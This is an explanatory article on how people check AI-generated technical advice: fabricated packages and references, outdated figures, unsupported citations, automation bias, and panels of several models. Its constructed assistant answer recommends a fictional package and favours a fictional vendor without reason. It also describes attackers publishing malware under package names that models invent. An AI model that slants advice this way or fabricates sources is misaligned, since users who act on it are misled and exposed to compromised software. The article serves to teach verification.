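# Human review of AI-generated technical recommendations: what checking catches and what it misses

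## What a reviewer of AI advice has to catch

Human review of AI-generated technical recommendations means having a person check an AI system's advice before anyone acts on it. The system is usually a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to write by predicting what is likely to come next. People ask these models which software library to use, how thick a cable a circuit needs, or how to configure a database. The model's answer recommends an action based on factual claims, some of which it leaves unstated. Users are normally told to verify the answer first, but not which errors to look for, and methods of checking differ considerably in which errors they can catch.

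The wording of AI advice gives a reviewer little help in judging whether it is correct. In a human adviser, ease with a field's vocabulary is a fair (though imperfect) sign of competence, because most people gain both in the same years of work. A language model learns the vocabulary from text, and can write "10,000 iterations" as fluently as "600,000 iterations" when only the second is right. A confident tone is no better a guide, because technical documentation consists mostly of flat declarative sentences and a model trained on it tends to write the same way, whether or not its figures are current.

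Explaining a recommendation helps a reader who tests the explanation, and perhaps few others. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants in total. They concluded that explanations can make an AI system more acceptable to users but often do too little to make their decisions more accurate. An explanation that is too technical or too simple can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. The review covers AI decision aids in general, so it applies to chat assistants partly by analogy.

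### A constructed example: storing passwords

Suppose a software team has to store its users' passwords. A well-designed system stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse, so someone who steals the database has to guess passwords and hash every guess. Programmers use deliberately slow functions, such as Argon2id, PBKDF2 and bcrypt, so that each guess takes longer.

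The team asks an AI assistant what to do. The answer here is a made-up example, not a real assistant's output, and the package and vendor are fictional.

> Hash new passwords with Argon2id, using the `argonvault` package. On servers without Argon2id, PBKDF2 with 10,000 iterations is enough; see section 5.1.1 of NIST SP 800-63B-4. Old bcrypt hashes at cost 12 can stay in the database until each user next logs in. If you'd rather not run this yourselves, Corvane's hosted login service does all of it and is the best choice for a team of your size.

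A busy developer could easily start typing the install command at this point. The answer has six faults.

**The package does not exist.** The name `argonvault` looks right because many real packages have names built on the same pattern, and real models do sometimes invent package names and references. A reference, package, function, figure or quotation that the model made up is a fabrication (most people call it a hallucination). The team will probably get an error message when it tries to install this one. But if a stranger has meanwhile registered the name and put malicious code behind it, the team could install that code.

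**The iteration count is outdated.** PBKDF2 repeats an inner hashing step, and the iteration count determines how long each password guess takes. The assistant's figure of 10,000 was a typical minimum in the 2017 edition of the password guidelines from NIST (the US National Institute of Standards and Technology). *Best practices for SASL password hashing and storage* (Whited, 2026) sets the minimum at 600,000. Computing time is proportional to the count, so if a team followed the assistant's advice, a thief could test each guess in one-sixtieth of the time it would take at Whited's minimum.

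No official number flatly contradicts the old one, though. Whited's document is a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols, and a draft can still change. The edition of the NIST guidelines now in force is by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, and they give no iteration count at all. They ask for a cost as high as practical without harm to the server's performance, and for increases as computers get faster. A reviewer therefore has to put together the dates of the guidance, the direction in which it has moved, and a timing test on the team's own servers. (Whited suggests that a delay of about a quarter of a second may be acceptable for an ordinary login.)

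**The cited section is about something else.** SP 800-63B-4, by Temoshok and colleagues, is a real document, but its section 5.1.1 covers browser cookies. The rules for storing passwords are in section 3.1.1.2. This is an unsupported citation, meaning that a real source is cited for something it does not say. The mistake may have come from the older edition, where NIST covered passwords in section 5.1.1, under the name "memorized secrets", and gave the figure of 10,000 a few paragraphs later. That edition is still online, so a reviewer who searches for the section number and lands there will find both the password rules and the 10,000 figure, and will accept two errors as correct.

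**The answer favours one vendor without a reason.** Everything it tells the team about Corvane's service may be true, but it calls Corvane "the best choice" without giving an alternative, price or criterion. A slanted recommendation is one whose individual claims are true but whose choice of options or emphasis favours one answer without good reason. Naming a single vendor is not always a fault, and Corvane might win a fair comparison, but the team has no way of knowing. A reviewer who checks the answer sentence by sentence against Corvane's documentation will probably pass it.

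**A warning is missing.** The sentence about bcrypt is correct, since 12 is the minimum cost that Whited gives for older systems. But bcrypt limits passwords to between 50 and 72 bytes, depending on the implementation. Temoshok and colleagues recommend that systems permit passwords of at least 64 characters, and they require systems to check the entire password. Sixty-four unaccented English letters take up 64 bytes, which fits in only some implementations, and 40 Cyrillic letters take up 80 bytes in the usual encoding, which is too long for all of them. If the software silently drops the excess, two long passwords that differ only in the dropped part will open the same account. The answer omits the limit rather than misstating it, so a reviewer has no claim about it to look up.

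**The advice is right in general and wrong for this system.** Whited recommends Argon2id for all new password storage, so the opening sentence suits most teams, leaving the package aside. But this team is building a login system for a US federal agency, and nobody mentioned that in the question. Temoshok and colleagues require that the cryptography in a login server run for a federal agency pass validation under FIPS 140, the federal standard for cryptographic modules, even at the lowest of their three levels of assurance. Outside one family of login protocols, Whited still recommends PBKDF2 only where FIPS 140 compliance is required. The team therefore needs PBKDF2, which the assistant offered as a fallback with an iteration count that is far too low.

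### Error types and the evidence that exposes them

| Error type | In the password example | Evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | `argonvault` is not a real package | The package registry: whether the name exists and, if so, who publishes it and since when |
| Outdated value | 10,000 iterations for PBKDF2 | Current guidance, with its date, and a timing test on the team's servers |
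| Unsupported citation | Section 5.1.1 is about browser cookies | The text of that section, in the edition that the answer cites |
| Slanted recommendation | Corvane is "the best choice" | The team's own criteria, applied equally to other services and to the option of running the system in-house |
| Omitted warning | Nothing about bcrypt's length limit | The documentation of the bcrypt library, or a login attempt with a very long password whose last character is wrong |
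| Right in general, wrong here | Argon2id on a federal system | The contract and the system's requirements, read by someone who knows that they matter |

The evidence that settles a claim mostly comes from an authoritative source independent of the AI, such as a standard, official documentation, a package registry, a dataset, or a test that someone runs. How a reviewer finds that evidence varies. When the answer states a package name, an iteration count or a section number, a reviewer who knows nothing about the project can look each one up.

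The missing warning is harder to catch. Trying to log in with an overlong password would reveal a length limit in a minute, but only someone who already suspects a limit would think to try it. The federal requirement is in documents that the assistant never had. No single record can settle the choice of vendor, because which service is best depends on what the team wants from it.

### Detection rate, false alarm rate and residual error

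Three quantities describe how well a check works. The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the check flags. The false alarm rate is the share of correct recommendations that it wrongly flags. Residual error is the share of accepted recommendations that are wrong.

In a hypothetical set of 200 recommendations, 40 are wrong and 160 are correct. A reviewer flags 30 of the wrong ones and 16 of the correct ones, and the team discards all 46.

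- The detection rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%.
- The false alarm rate is 16 out of 160, or 10%.
- The team accepts the 10 wrong recommendations that the reviewer missed and the 144 correct ones that the reviewer let through. Residual error is 10 out of 154, or about 6.5%.

Without any review it would have been 20%. In general, if *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong before review, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

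residual error = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

Residual error thus depends on the advice as well as the reviewer. If half of the assistant's recommendations on a subject are wrong, residual error rises to about 22% for the same reviewer, with the same 75% detection rate and 10% false alarm rate. A team therefore can't learn much from the detection rate alone about how much bad advice it is acting on. The detection rate is also easy to inflate, because a reviewer who flags everything detects 100% of the errors, but with a false alarm rate of 100% and no advice left for the team to use.

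The arithmetic holds only if the team throws flagged advice away, but people tend to repair it. A developer who gets an error when installing `argonvault` will find a real Argon2id library and substitute it. By the definition above, the check has succeeded, because the recommendation was wrong and the developer noticed. But five of the six faults are still there, so a fair measurement of residual error has to examine the advice as the team finally used it.

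### Automation bias

Human reviewers' detection rates vary, although the discussion so far has treated them as fixed. One reason for the variation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. Romeo and Conti describe people favouring an automated recommendation over their own judgement even when they have contradictory and more accurate information.

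The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice without checking it against another source, such as by setting PBKDF2 to 10,000 iterations because the assistant recommended it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, a team might never test long passwords because the answer contained no warning about them. A review procedure of the form "verify every claim in the answer" addresses only errors of commission, because it gives the reviewer no reason to look for missing claims.

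*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* also distinguishes weak from strong automation bias by what the user knows. In the weak form, users follow the system's cues, or its silence, without consulting contrary evidence that is easily available. In the strong form, they do so despite being aware of such evidence. A reviewer who never opens section 5.1.1 shows the weak form. A reviewer shows the strong form by opening it, seeing the heading about browser cookies, and approving the advice anyway on the assumption that it referred to a different edition. Requiring reviewers to open every cited source would help the first reviewer but not the second, who has already opened it.

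Romeo and Conti report from earlier reviews that workload and time pressure increase the bias, and that experience can reduce it but doesn't remove it. The harder it is to verify that a system is working correctly, the more likely people are to trust it too much. If that also holds for technical advice, reviewers will check least carefully for the faults that take the most work to find, such as the federal requirement. Romeo and Conti's own search covered peer-reviewed journal articles from 2015 to April 2025 and left out preprints and conference papers, where much of the research on language models appears first, so there is less evidence on current assistants than the number of studies suggests. People who distrust a system make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice, which shows up in a review process as false alarms.

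High accuracy can strengthen the bias, because people stop checking a system they have come to regard as reliable. As a hypothetical illustration, suppose the assistant in the numerical example improves until only 5% of its recommendations are wrong. If the reviewer still caught 75% of the wrong recommendations and flagged 10% of the correct ones, residual error would fall from 6.5% to about 1.4%. But if, after months of finding almost nothing, the reviewer flagged only one in ten wrong recommendations and no correct ones, residual error would be about 4.5%, and most of the benefit of the better assistant would be lost.

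## Checking claims against authoritative sources

The most direct way to verify AI advice is to compare each factual claim with a record that doesn't depend on the AI. The work has five steps:

1. Split the recommendation into separate claims.
2. Check that every package, document or other thing it names exists.
3. Check that each cited source supports the claim attached to it.
4. Check the source's version and date, and whether it applies to the system at hand.
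5. Run any code, command or setting that allows a test.

Checking names first lets a reviewer reject a hopeless answer early, because looking up a name takes seconds and reading part of a standard can take an hour. Running code comes last, partly for safety, because installing a package can execute whatever code its publisher put there.

### Splitting the answer into claims

The assistant's password advice has four sentences, but a reviewer can find at least eleven claims in them:

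- Argon2id is a good choice for new passwords.
- A package called `argonvault` exists.
- That package implements Argon2id correctly.
- PBKDF2 is an acceptable substitute on servers without Argon2id.
- For PBKDF2, 10,000 iterations are enough.
- SP 800-63B-4 has a section 5.1.1.
- That section supports the advice on PBKDF2.
- Old bcrypt hashes at cost 12 are strong enough to keep for now.
- The team can replace each of them when its user next logs in.
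- Corvane's hosted service does all of this.
- Corvane is the best choice for a team of this size.

Splitting an answer into separate claims doesn't find errors by itself, but it stops reviewers from accepting a false claim because it sits beside a true one. Without it, a developer who knows that Argon2id is sound may accept the whole first sentence, including the invented package. Splitting also exposes claims that the answer only implies, such as the third one on the list.

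Checking a short answer this way takes a few minutes, but a long one may contain too many claims to check equally well, so the reviewer has to choose which to prioritize. David Resnik, a research-integrity specialist at the US National Institutes of Health, argued in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that the right response to an invented citation depends on what the citation supports. He was discussing whether journals should retract papers, but the same test works for sorting claims. The iteration count determines how well the passwords are protected, so it deserves more time than a reference that only gives background.

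### Packages that do not exist

Python developers install most packages from a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript developers from one called npm. Anyone can check that a package exists by looking up its name in the relevant registry. This takes seconds, and a program can do it for every package name in a project.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, were the first to measure on a large scale how often language models invent package names. They collected 576,000 code samples by giving 16 models thousands of programming requests, some taken from Stack Overflow and some written by a model from the descriptions of popular packages. They took package names from install commands in the output and also asked each model which packages its code and the original task required. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from lists of PyPI and npm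 packages dated January 10, 2024.

Of the 2.23 million package names the models generated, 440,445 (19.7%) were invented. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all three of them from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open-source ones. When the researchers took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times, 43% of the names came back all ten times and 39% never reappeared. A developer who is reassured when the same model suggests the same package again may therefore still be looking at an invented name.

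Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same requests to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned were invented. The one open-weight model (a model that anyone can download) did no worse than the commercial ones. These rates are roughly the same as those of the best models of 2024, but the comparison is loose. Churilov took names only from install commands and import statements, without asking the models for lists, and the requests had been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

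Small models can still be far worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models had an average hallucination rate of 24.7% in Python, and one model with 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half of its package names. Letting the models consult retrieved package information before answering reduced the average to 11.5%. A team that runs a small model on its own machines therefore shouldn't assume that its rate will match a leading commercial model's.

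#### When an attacker has registered the name

An existence check can also pass a dangerous package. Suppose an attacker asks popular models many programming questions, collects the nonexistent package names they recommend, and publishes malware under one of them. According to Churilov, anyone with an email address can do this, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews a first upload. Before the upload, a developer who looks up the name learns that the package doesn't exist. Afterwards, the developer finds a page, an install command and a version number, so the package passes the check. Spracklen and colleagues noted this weakness in their own method, since some names on their lists of real packages could already have been planted.

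Developers do install packages whose names AI models have invented. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes an experiment in which Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing. It had 30,000 downloads in three months. Download counts usually include automated copying, so the number of developers was probably smaller.

Attackers seem to have used the opportunity rarely so far. Churilov followed 2,282 invented names for about six months, during which people registered 25 of them (1.1%). At least one carried malware. Most of the others were ordinary published packages whose contents he did not inspect, and some may have come from researchers or defenders reserving a name. He also found that models still suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. The npm registry had replaced 13 of these packages with placeholders,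 so looking up a name with a known history of malware can still return a page.

It is more useful to check who publishes the package, when its first version appeared, and whether an established project links to it. If the first version was uploaded after the model's training data ends, the model can't have learned the name from that package, though it might have found it through a web search. It is safer to ignore the suggested name at first and search for packages by what they need to do. For example, a developer can check which library the documentation for Argon2 or the team's web framework recommends. This takes perhaps ten minutes rather than ten seconds, and it won't reveal whether someone has tampered with the latest version of a trusted package.

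### References that do not exist

For a book, article or standard, the reviewer searches a catalogue or the publisher's site. All the details in the reference have to lead to the same work, because an invented reference often contains real parts. Nature (2026) describes an invented reference whose title was close to that of a preprint (a paper released before peer review) that the researcher Cabanac had posted in 2021. The reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers assign) did not lead to the preprint. A reviewer who searched only for the title might have found the preprint and accepted the reference.

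AI can invent references even when the task is clerical. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), a Chinese news article, describes how two Israeli scientists used Microsoft Copilot to turn article numbers from PubMed, the US index of biomedical research, into a formatted reference list. They did not check the list, and most of its dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. The journal *PNAS* retracted their paper in July 2026. Looking up the references would have taken well under an hour, but skipping this check seems to be common. In a survey of 97 researchers cited by Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, 41.5% pasted in reference entries without checking them.

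#### What the large audits counted

*Fabricated citations*, a 2026 letter to *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, measured how many invented references reach the medical literature. The team extracted 125.6 million references from 2.47 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive, covering January 2023 to February 2026. They kept the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed number.

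Their program fetched the catalogue record behind each number and compared it with the details printed in the paper. If the two did not match, the program applied filters, including a language model, to remove formatting quirks, and then searched four databases for the reference. A reference found in none of them counted as fabricated. If a database contained the work but the number belonged to something else, it counted as an ordinary reference error.

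The team classified 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and estimated the program's precision, the share of flagged references that are actually fabricated, at 91%. At that rate, perhaps 360 of the 4,046 were flagged by mistake. The detection rate can't be estimated from the sample because it doesn't show how many fabricated references the program missed.

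Automatic checking on this scale is difficult because fabricated references are rare. The program flagged about one reference in 24,000. If it had wrongly flagged just one correct reference in 10,000, it would have produced some 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the total number it flagged. In an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz called this the hardest technical problem of the project, though it doesn't arise for a person checking twenty references by hand.

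The count is probably much too low. An invented article has no PubMed number of its own, so the team could detect one only if the reference carried another article's number. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references, including those in preprints, and estimated 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. The two audits covered different collections, which explains part of the gap, but the requirement for a PubMed number may explain much of the rest. That requirement also excluded 23% of the references, mostly to websites, books and reports, which are the kinds of source technical advice tends to cite.

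No version of this matching rule would find an unsupported citation, because the program compares a reference with a catalogue record and never reads the sentence that the reference is supposed to support. If a paper on heart surgery cites a real article on asthma, with the right title and number, the reference passes. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that invented references were the "low-hanging fruit", and that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations are the bigger problem.

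The same Columbia University team then studied science and engineering papers, and *PNAS* published the results in autumn 2026. According to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), which carries the university's announcement, the team examined 500,000 papers and checked the 21.6 million references with a DOI. They classified 1,135 references in 619 papers as fabricated. Two experts reviewed 400 of the flagged references and confirmed that 85.8% were fabricated. The share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in the first quarter of 2026. More than a third of the fabricated references were in just 27 papers, so one bad reference in a document is a good reason to check all the others.

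#### Are invented references disappearing?

In late November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". That is plausible for tools that search the web before they answer, because a search returns pages that exist. Published papers are not yet enough to test the claim, because biomedical papers usually take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so those from early 2026 mostly reflect the tools authors used in 2025.

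Direct tests of models are less encouraging. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on the same hundred or so legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but performance fell again with the later GPT-5.1, which invented 6.57% of its citations. Newer models also cited more cases per document, so readers had more to check. Business News This Week mentions a September preprint, not yet peer reviewed, in which 26 models fabricated an average of 55% of the medical references that a Columbia team requested, although that average shows little about how the best models performed.

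On this evidence, a reviewer can't skip checking that cited sources exist, but may find fewer errors this way when the assistant has looked up its sources.

### Whether the source supports the claim

In *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, Lee gives barristers the rule that a case they cite must exist and must contain what they attribute to it. Checking the second requirement takes longer, because a person has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim.

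The best recent measurement of the difference comes from HalluHard, a set of 950 test questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Researchers in Switzerland and Germany put each question to a model, followed by two further questions. They then judged separately whether each cited source existed and whether it supported the model's statement. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives the results for Claude Opus 4.5 on the research questions:

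| Error | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| The cited source does not check out | 38.6% | 7% |
| The source does not support the content | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Web search removed about four fifths of the citations to nonexistent sources and about two thirds of the claims that the cited source didn't support. With search on, unsupported claims were roughly four times as common as nonexistent sources. This makes sense because a search engine supplies a real address, but the model still writes the accompanying sentence and can add details that the page lacks. Across all four subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, the best system tested, still gave incorrect information in about 30% of cases. GPT-5.2 Thinking with search did so in 38.2%. Both models date from late 2025, and current ones may do better.

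People also make citation errors without AI. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) repeats an estimate from earlier reviews that about one in four references in medical journal articles contains an error. That figure isn't directly comparable with HalluHard's, because a reference error may be only a wrong page number. Still, it's a reason not to assume that citations in published papers have been checked.

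A mismatched citation can be obvious from the source's title alone. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* describes a retracted study of China's space industry with errors in 17 of its roughly 40 references. One of the study's sources was a Chinese government policy document on eye health.

Reviewers are more likely to miss a mismatch when the cited source is on the right topic. Suppose the assistant had cited section 3.1.1.2, which does contain the rules for storing passwords. The heading and most of the text would fit, but the section gives no iteration count, so it can't support the claim that 10,000 is enough. The reviewer has to look for the number itself and any conditions the source attaches to it. Reading only an extract picked out by the AI is quicker, but it lets the system under review choose the evidence.

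Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, compared 36 academic-style documents from four AI systems and found that stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references. Without such requirements, the systems made unsupported claims more often. This suggests that asking for sources partly replaces one kind of error with another, though 36 documents are too few for firm conclusions. Asking for citations may still be worthwhile, because a reviewer can test a false reference faster than a claim with no source.

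To check a claim against its source, a reviewer needs access to the full source, which may be behind a paywall, and enough knowledge to understand it. A claim can pass this check and still be wrong if the source is wrong. It can also pass when the source is accurate but the assistant chose it because it favours one option.

### Version, date and applicability

A source can exist, support the answer's claim exactly, and still be the wrong one to follow, as the 2017 NIST guidelines are for the iteration count. The reviewer first checks whether the document is current, replaced, withdrawn or still a draft, and whether it is the edition the answer cites. For software, the reviewer compares the version in the documentation with the one the team runs, because a function may have been added after the team's version or removed before it.

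AI systems often get software versions wrong. Compare the Cloud reports that Sonatype tested nearly 37,000 AI recommendations on upgrading software components and found that about one in 16 was a hallucination. The figure is only a rough guide, because Sonatype sells tools for managing components and has a commercial interest in the finding, and because the models ranged from small ones to GPT-5.2. Newer models increasingly advised "no change", which gives a reviewer no invented version number to catch. To check that advice, the reviewer has to look up which newer versions exist and what they fix.

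Checking whether a recommendation applies to the team's system is the harder half of this step. To see that Argon2id is wrong for the federal login system, the reviewer has to compare a public standard with the team's contract. This takes minutes if the reviewer has both documents, but a reviewer who has never heard of FIPS 140 has no reason to open the contract.

### Running what can be run

The team can test some claims instead of looking them up. They can try to install `argonvault` to see whether a package with that name exists, run a short program to check whether a function takes the arguments the assistant gave it, and time the login code to see how long a hash takes on their own servers.

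The first of these is the dangerous case, because if an attacker owns the name, installing the package to test the advice may itself carry out the attack. The reviewer should look at the registry page first and then install the package on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or keys. Churilov was even more careful with a registered name printed in his own paper. He downloaded the archive and listed its contents without installing or running anything.

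Running the code usually finds functions that don't exist, wrong commands and settings that a program rejects, but it is much less likely to find insecure settings that work. PBKDF2 stores and checks passwords just as correctly with 10,000 iterations as with 600,000, so every ordinary test of the login page will pass. Only a timing test would show the difference, and the tester would need to know what delay to aim for.

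The tests may be faulty. For example, an old test that checks whether each stored hash begins with bcrypt's prefix will raise a false alarm on a correct Argon2id installation. If all the sample passwords are short, the same suite will miss errors caused by bcrypt's length limit. When a recommendation fails a test, the reviewer has to work out which of them is wrong. That requires reading the test to see what it measures, and many teams don't plan time for it.

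### Three official reports with false references

The European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, the consultancy Deloitte and the South African government have all published documents with references that AI had invented or garbled. The news site iAfrica describes the three cases.

The EU cybersecurity agency ENISA admitted that two threat reports from 2025 contained sources invented by AI. In one of them, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a public university in Germany, identified the errors, and *Der Spiegel* reported them. Chiara Gallese, who researches AI law, blamed the lack of a mandatory verification step. She was judging from outside the agency, but whatever review ENISA carried out did miss the errors.

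Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned a report from Deloitte. Academics alleged that it contained fake references and invented quotations, and the *Australian Financial Review* reported the allegations in August 2025. Deloitte later confirmed to the government that generative AI had led to errors in footnotes and the reference list. It issued a corrected version and refunded part of its fee. Neither Deloitte's checks nor the department's had stopped the original report from being issued.

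South Africa's government published a draft national policy on AI in April 2026 and withdrew it the same month. The civil rights group Article One wrote that AI had invented at least six of the draft's 67 sources, and the news outlet News24 reported that several of the journals the policy cited did not exist. The minister, Solly Malatsi, said that someone had probably included AI-generated citations without proper verification. He promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance, so someone had evidently been assigned to check the draft.

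Each time, outsiders found the errors only after publication, presumably by trying to look up the sources. The publishers could have done this first.

If it takes two minutes to confirm that a footnote leads to a real source, checking all 492 of ENISA's footnotes would have taken only about 16 hours. Checking that each source supports its sentence would take 164 hours, or about four working weeks, at twenty minutes per footnote, so an agency in a hurry might reasonably check only the most important claims that thoroughly.

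A small spot check could easily have missed the errors. With 26 wrong footnotes among 492, a reviewer who opens ten at random has about a 58% chance of finding nothing wrong, and one who opens fifty has about a 6% chance. Even when a sample turns up an error, it only shows that the document has a problem, and the reviewer still has to open all the other footnotes to find the rest.

### When the source itself is wrong

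These cases also affect anyone who checks AI advice against official documents. A developer verifying an assistant's statement about ransomware might well consult an ENISA threat report. ENISA is independent of the assistant, but if one of its writers took a reference from another chatbot, the report is a less independent check than it appears.

By the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers that Topaz and colleagues flagged, and Topaz said that other papers continue to cite them. Five web pages that repeat a figure may also have all taken it from one source, possibly a language model. For a claim that matters, the reviewer should therefore follow the citation back to the original data, test or ruling.

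An accurate record can also mislead a reviewer who uses it incorrectly. Earlier versions of Churilov's study compared package names with lists saved in 2025, which lacked packages that had appeared since. They also sometimes compared the wrong kind of name. Python code often imports a package under a different name from the one used to install it. For example, a program that uses the PyYAML package contains `import yaml`. As a result, the earlier versions counted some correct import statements as inventions. When Churilov corrected these and other faults and checked the live registries, the rate of invented names fell by about a fifth for every model.

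*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* shows a similar risk. Some modules come with Python itself and need no entry in PyPI. Counting them as hallucinations would have raised the average hallucination rate from 24.7% to 32.3%. A reviewer who can't find a name in the registry should therefore check whether it is part of the language or is listed under another name before rejecting the advice.

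Most of this procedure can't catch omissions, because every step starts from a claim in the answer. Reading a little beyond the relevant passage helps. For example, the documentation that confirms bcrypt's cost setting may mention the password length limit a few lines later, where a curious reviewer would notice it.

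## Asking several models and trusting their agreement

A reviewer who lacks the time or knowledge to look up every claim can put the same question to several AI models and treat their agreement as evidence that the answer is right. This method, called multi-model consensus, takes a few minutes, and another model may mention a warning that the first one left out. But models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake, and their agreement would then make the wrong answer look safe.

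### How to ask a panel

The reviewer starts with a question that doesn't contain the answer under review, such as "What is the current minimum iteration count for PBKDF2, and which document sets it?" Asking "Are 10,000 iterations enough for PBKDF2?" is a worse test because it gives every model the same number to start from. Each model answers in a fresh conversation, without seeing the others' answers.

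The reviewer then groups the answers that mean the same thing. This is easy for a single number but harder for a page of advice, since two assistants may recommend the same algorithm with different settings. Comparing answers claim by claim therefore works better. With code, the reviewer can compare behaviour instead of text. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) counted two programs as agreeing if they produced identical outputs for the same test inputs.

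The answer that the most models give wins the vote, and the share of models that gave it is a rough measure of confidence. If the models disagree, the reviewer takes the question to more models, the documentation or a person. Liu tested a version in which two models answer every question and two more join only when the first two disagree. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems, the first two disagreed on 11%. The procedure used an average of 2.2 model answers per problem and matched the 95.6% accuracy of asking all four models every time. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the first two disagreed on 70%, so the procedure saved far fewer model answers.

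Self-consistency is a different method, which asks one model the same question many times and takes its most common answer. This removes random errors, but a model that has learned a wrong fact will usually repeat it, just as many invented package names came back ten times out of ten. If models instead read and criticise each other's answers, those answers are no longer independent, and the reviewer can't tell whether models that agree would have reached the same answer alone.

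Error correlation measures how much two checkers fail on the same items. It is 0 when their failures are unrelated and 1 when they always fail together. Across five benchmarks (standard question sets with known answers), Liu measured an average correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model, and 0.47 between models from different companies. Switching to another company's model therefore helps, but much of the correlation remains.

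### Independent programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification, and the majority output counts as correct. This can greatly reduce errors if the programs' failures are unrelated. Two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would then both fail on only one input in a million.

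Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether failures in separately written programs are unrelated. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program, which had already been run on several million test cases.

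Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Knight and Leveson found 1,255 such inputs, about ten times as many. On two of them, eight programs failed at once.

The students had worked separately, but some had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that some parts of a problem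 are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume the versions fail independently, but not that it is useless. They also warned that their result came from one small program and might not apply to others. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The method has become affordable again because language models write programs cheaply, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with it.

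Some of the safety systems that Knight and Leveson describe compared the outputs of two programs instead of taking a vote. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and if their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. Swedish State Railways turned its signals red when two programs disagreed. Neither system had to determine which program was right, because each had a safe response to a disagreement.

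### The shared-error floor

The worst outcome for a panel is a unanimous wrong answer, because nothing in the votes reveals it. The rate at which this happens is the shared-error floor. Liu gives a formula for it with four inputs:

- *a* is the average accuracy of the models.
- *ρ* (rho) is their average error correlation.
- *s* is the shared-misconception rate, meaning the chance that a model that is wrong gives the one popular wrong answer instead of a mistake of its own.
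- *M* is the number of models.

Liu assumes that every question has its own difficulty, which is the same for all the models. A high *ρ* means that most questions are either easy for the whole panel or hard for the whole panel. With difficulties that follow a beta distribution (a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1), the result is

floor = *s*ᴹ × [(1 − *a*)*k* / *k*] × [((1 − *a*)*k* + 1) / (*k* + 1)] × … × [((1 − *a*)*k* + *M* − 1) / (*k* + *M* − 1)], where *k* = 1/*ρ* − 1.

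Each square bracket corresponds to one model. The product of the brackets is the probability that all the models are wrong, and *s*ᴹ is the probability that, if they are all wrong, they all give the same popular wrong answer.

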